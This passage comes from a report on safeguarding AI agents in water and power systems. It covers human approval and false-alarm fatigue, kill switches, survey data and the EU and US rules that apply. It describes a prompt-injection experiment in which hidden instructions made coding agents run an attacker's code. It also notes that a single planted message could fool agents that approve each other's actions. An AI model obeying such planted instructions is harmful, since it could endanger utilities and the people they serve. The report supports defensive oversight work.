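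Requiring a person to approve each command keeps the agent from controlling machinery on its own, but the number of commands makes this difficult. If the pumping agent proposes a new setting every hour for three pumps at each of ten utilities, someone has to approve 720 settings a day, which takes 12 hours at a minute each.

Staff could review only the settings that a program flags as unusual, but nearly all of those flags could be false alarms. Suppose the program flags 1% of harmless settings, and one setting in 100,000 is malicious. Staff would then see about seven false alarms a day, and about 1,000 for every real attack. After four months of false alarms, many people would approve a malicious setting too. CISA and its partners warn that AI can overload operators with false alarms and lead them into further mistakes, and they advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the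 number of real problems.

Approval therefore works best for decisions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse. For example, staff could let the agent change pump speeds within a narrow range but require approval before it closes a main valve. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. But if all the agents use the same model and read the same email, one planted message could fool them all.

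Operators need a way to stop an agent when harm happens too fast for approval or gets past it. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among its suggested controls. CISA and its co-authors want a written plan that states when staff should disconnect a system and who may do it. They want the plan reviewed at least every quarter and tested at least every year. The test is essential because disconnecting one system can stop others that depend on it.

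A plant's contracts with its vendors affect whether it can practically cut off a hijacked vendor. CISA and its partners suggest that plants ask vendors for the ability to switch off AI features and to run equipment without a constant link to the vendor's cloud. A utility with both abilities could disconnect the vendor and keep its pumps running.

The December principles recommend teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other instruments and their own senses, since an experienced worker may hear that a pump is running badly. The zero-trust guide advises plants to keep tested backups and licensed engineering software on site, because staff may need the software to restore a controller.

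Manual operation limits physical effects only if there are enough trained people for all the sites that an attack reaches at once.

### Gradual adoption or no agents at all

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, thinks measures like these are not enough and advises against using agents in critical infrastructure. Its argument draws on an experiment in which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check outside software for security problems. Instructions hidden in the software made the agents run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the attack affected Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes that let the agents approve their own commands.

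Khlaaf and Milanov think language models mix data and instructions because of how they are designed, so they don't expect better training to fix the problem. They also doubt that human reviewers can make up for it, because under time pressure reviewers tend to trust automated advice and grow tired of approval requests.

The six agencies behind the agent guidance acknowledge many of the same weaknesses, including prompt injection, but still think organisations can adopt agents if they start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expand only after continuous evaluation. Agents can take over repetitive work, and the agencies see AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, which already has methods for containing software that may fail. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

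The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also seem to rule out, at least for now, an agent that sets the pumps for ten utilities. They say nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and such an agent would be hard to describe as low-risk. The two sides still disagree about whether it could earn more authority later.

An agent that earns more authority through a year without accidents has mostly shown that it is reliable in ordinary work. If nobody sent it a well-designed malicious message during that year, its record is little help in predicting how it would respond to one, and even less help in ruling out a dormant backdoor. Operators could test the agent with simulated attacks before each expansion of its authority, as the agencies advise, but attackers may find methods that the testers didn't try.

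AI Now's experiment, however, involved agents that could run any code on a computer. A plant could restrict its agent to a short list of commands and put a physical check between it and the equipment. The agent might still obey a planted message, but the attacker could use only those commands. AI Now's objection also doesn't apply well to learned controllers that read only sensor values, like those at Fadhili.

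The AI Now Institute's advice is more convincing for an agent that both reads outside text and commands equipment. Gradual adoption seems reasonable for an agent that analyses data behind a one-way link. AI Now would still object if that agent read untrusted material and its recommendations informed safety-critical decisions. The objection is strongest where reviewers accept nearly everything the agent recommends.

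Keeping agents out wouldn't protect a plant from attackers who bring their own AI, as in Monterrey.

### How many operators have these measures

Surveys suggest that many plants lack some basic protections. The SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) draws on answers from 330 people who work in the industry. Half of the incidents they reported began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a contractor's remote maintenance connection, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. About 40% of incidents interrupted operations. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access.

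*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for new threats. Organisations that included frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times more likely to report strong readiness. This may be because technicians know which valves still turn by hand, but organisations that were already better prepared may also be more likely to include them.

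Plans for manual operation were more common than advanced remote-access controls. In an older survey, from 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running industrial systems in a reduced or manual mode during an attack. The other 44% would have had to work out at least part of their response during the emergency.

People who answer security surveys are probably more interested in security than average, so small utilities like those in Minnesota may be worse prepared than these figures suggest. The figures also describe industrial security in general, so they don't show how many plants that use AI agents limit the agents' permissions or check their commands.

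Legal requirements may help. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. The rules may have done little to keep attackers out but limited what they could do once inside. But the survey doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference, because regulated sites may also be larger and richer.

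### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to specific uses listed in the Act, including AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

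Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, protect the systems against attacks such as data poisoning, and design them so a person can intervene or stop them safely. These duties cover several of the measures above. But an agent that schedules pumps to save electricity may not count as a safety component, even though hijacking it could leave a town without water. A regulator could argue that it does, because its failure could endanger people.

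The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to fleets of connected devices. It covers most products with software and a network connection, and the maker's remote services that those products need to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, their products must have no known exploitable flaws when sold and must come with secure default settings, and manufacturers must provide security updates. A cloud service that let one customer control everyone's vacuums would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But most of these duties will not apply to products already on the market unless the maker substantially modifies the products.

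The Act also requires automatic security updates where appropriate. These fix flaws quickly, but they also let an attacker who controls the update service reach the whole fleet quickly. The Act doesn't specify how many machines should receive an update first or how long to wait before updating the rest.

The EU's NIS2 directive already requires many medium-sized and large energy and water companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline.

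In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces binding cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage power system, under federal oversight. The standards require measures such as protected network boundaries and control of remote access, with stricter duties for facilities whose loss would do more harm. An AI agent connected to covered equipment would have to meet these standards, although they were not written for AI agents. They generally don't cover home boilers or rooftop solar inverters.

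Federal requirements for water systems are weaker. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic controls, and to prepare an emergency plan. It doesn't require them to divide their networks or change default passwords. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued. Braham, where the treatment plant's pump stopped in July 2026, has fewer than 2,000 residents, so even the 2018 law appears not to apply to its water system.
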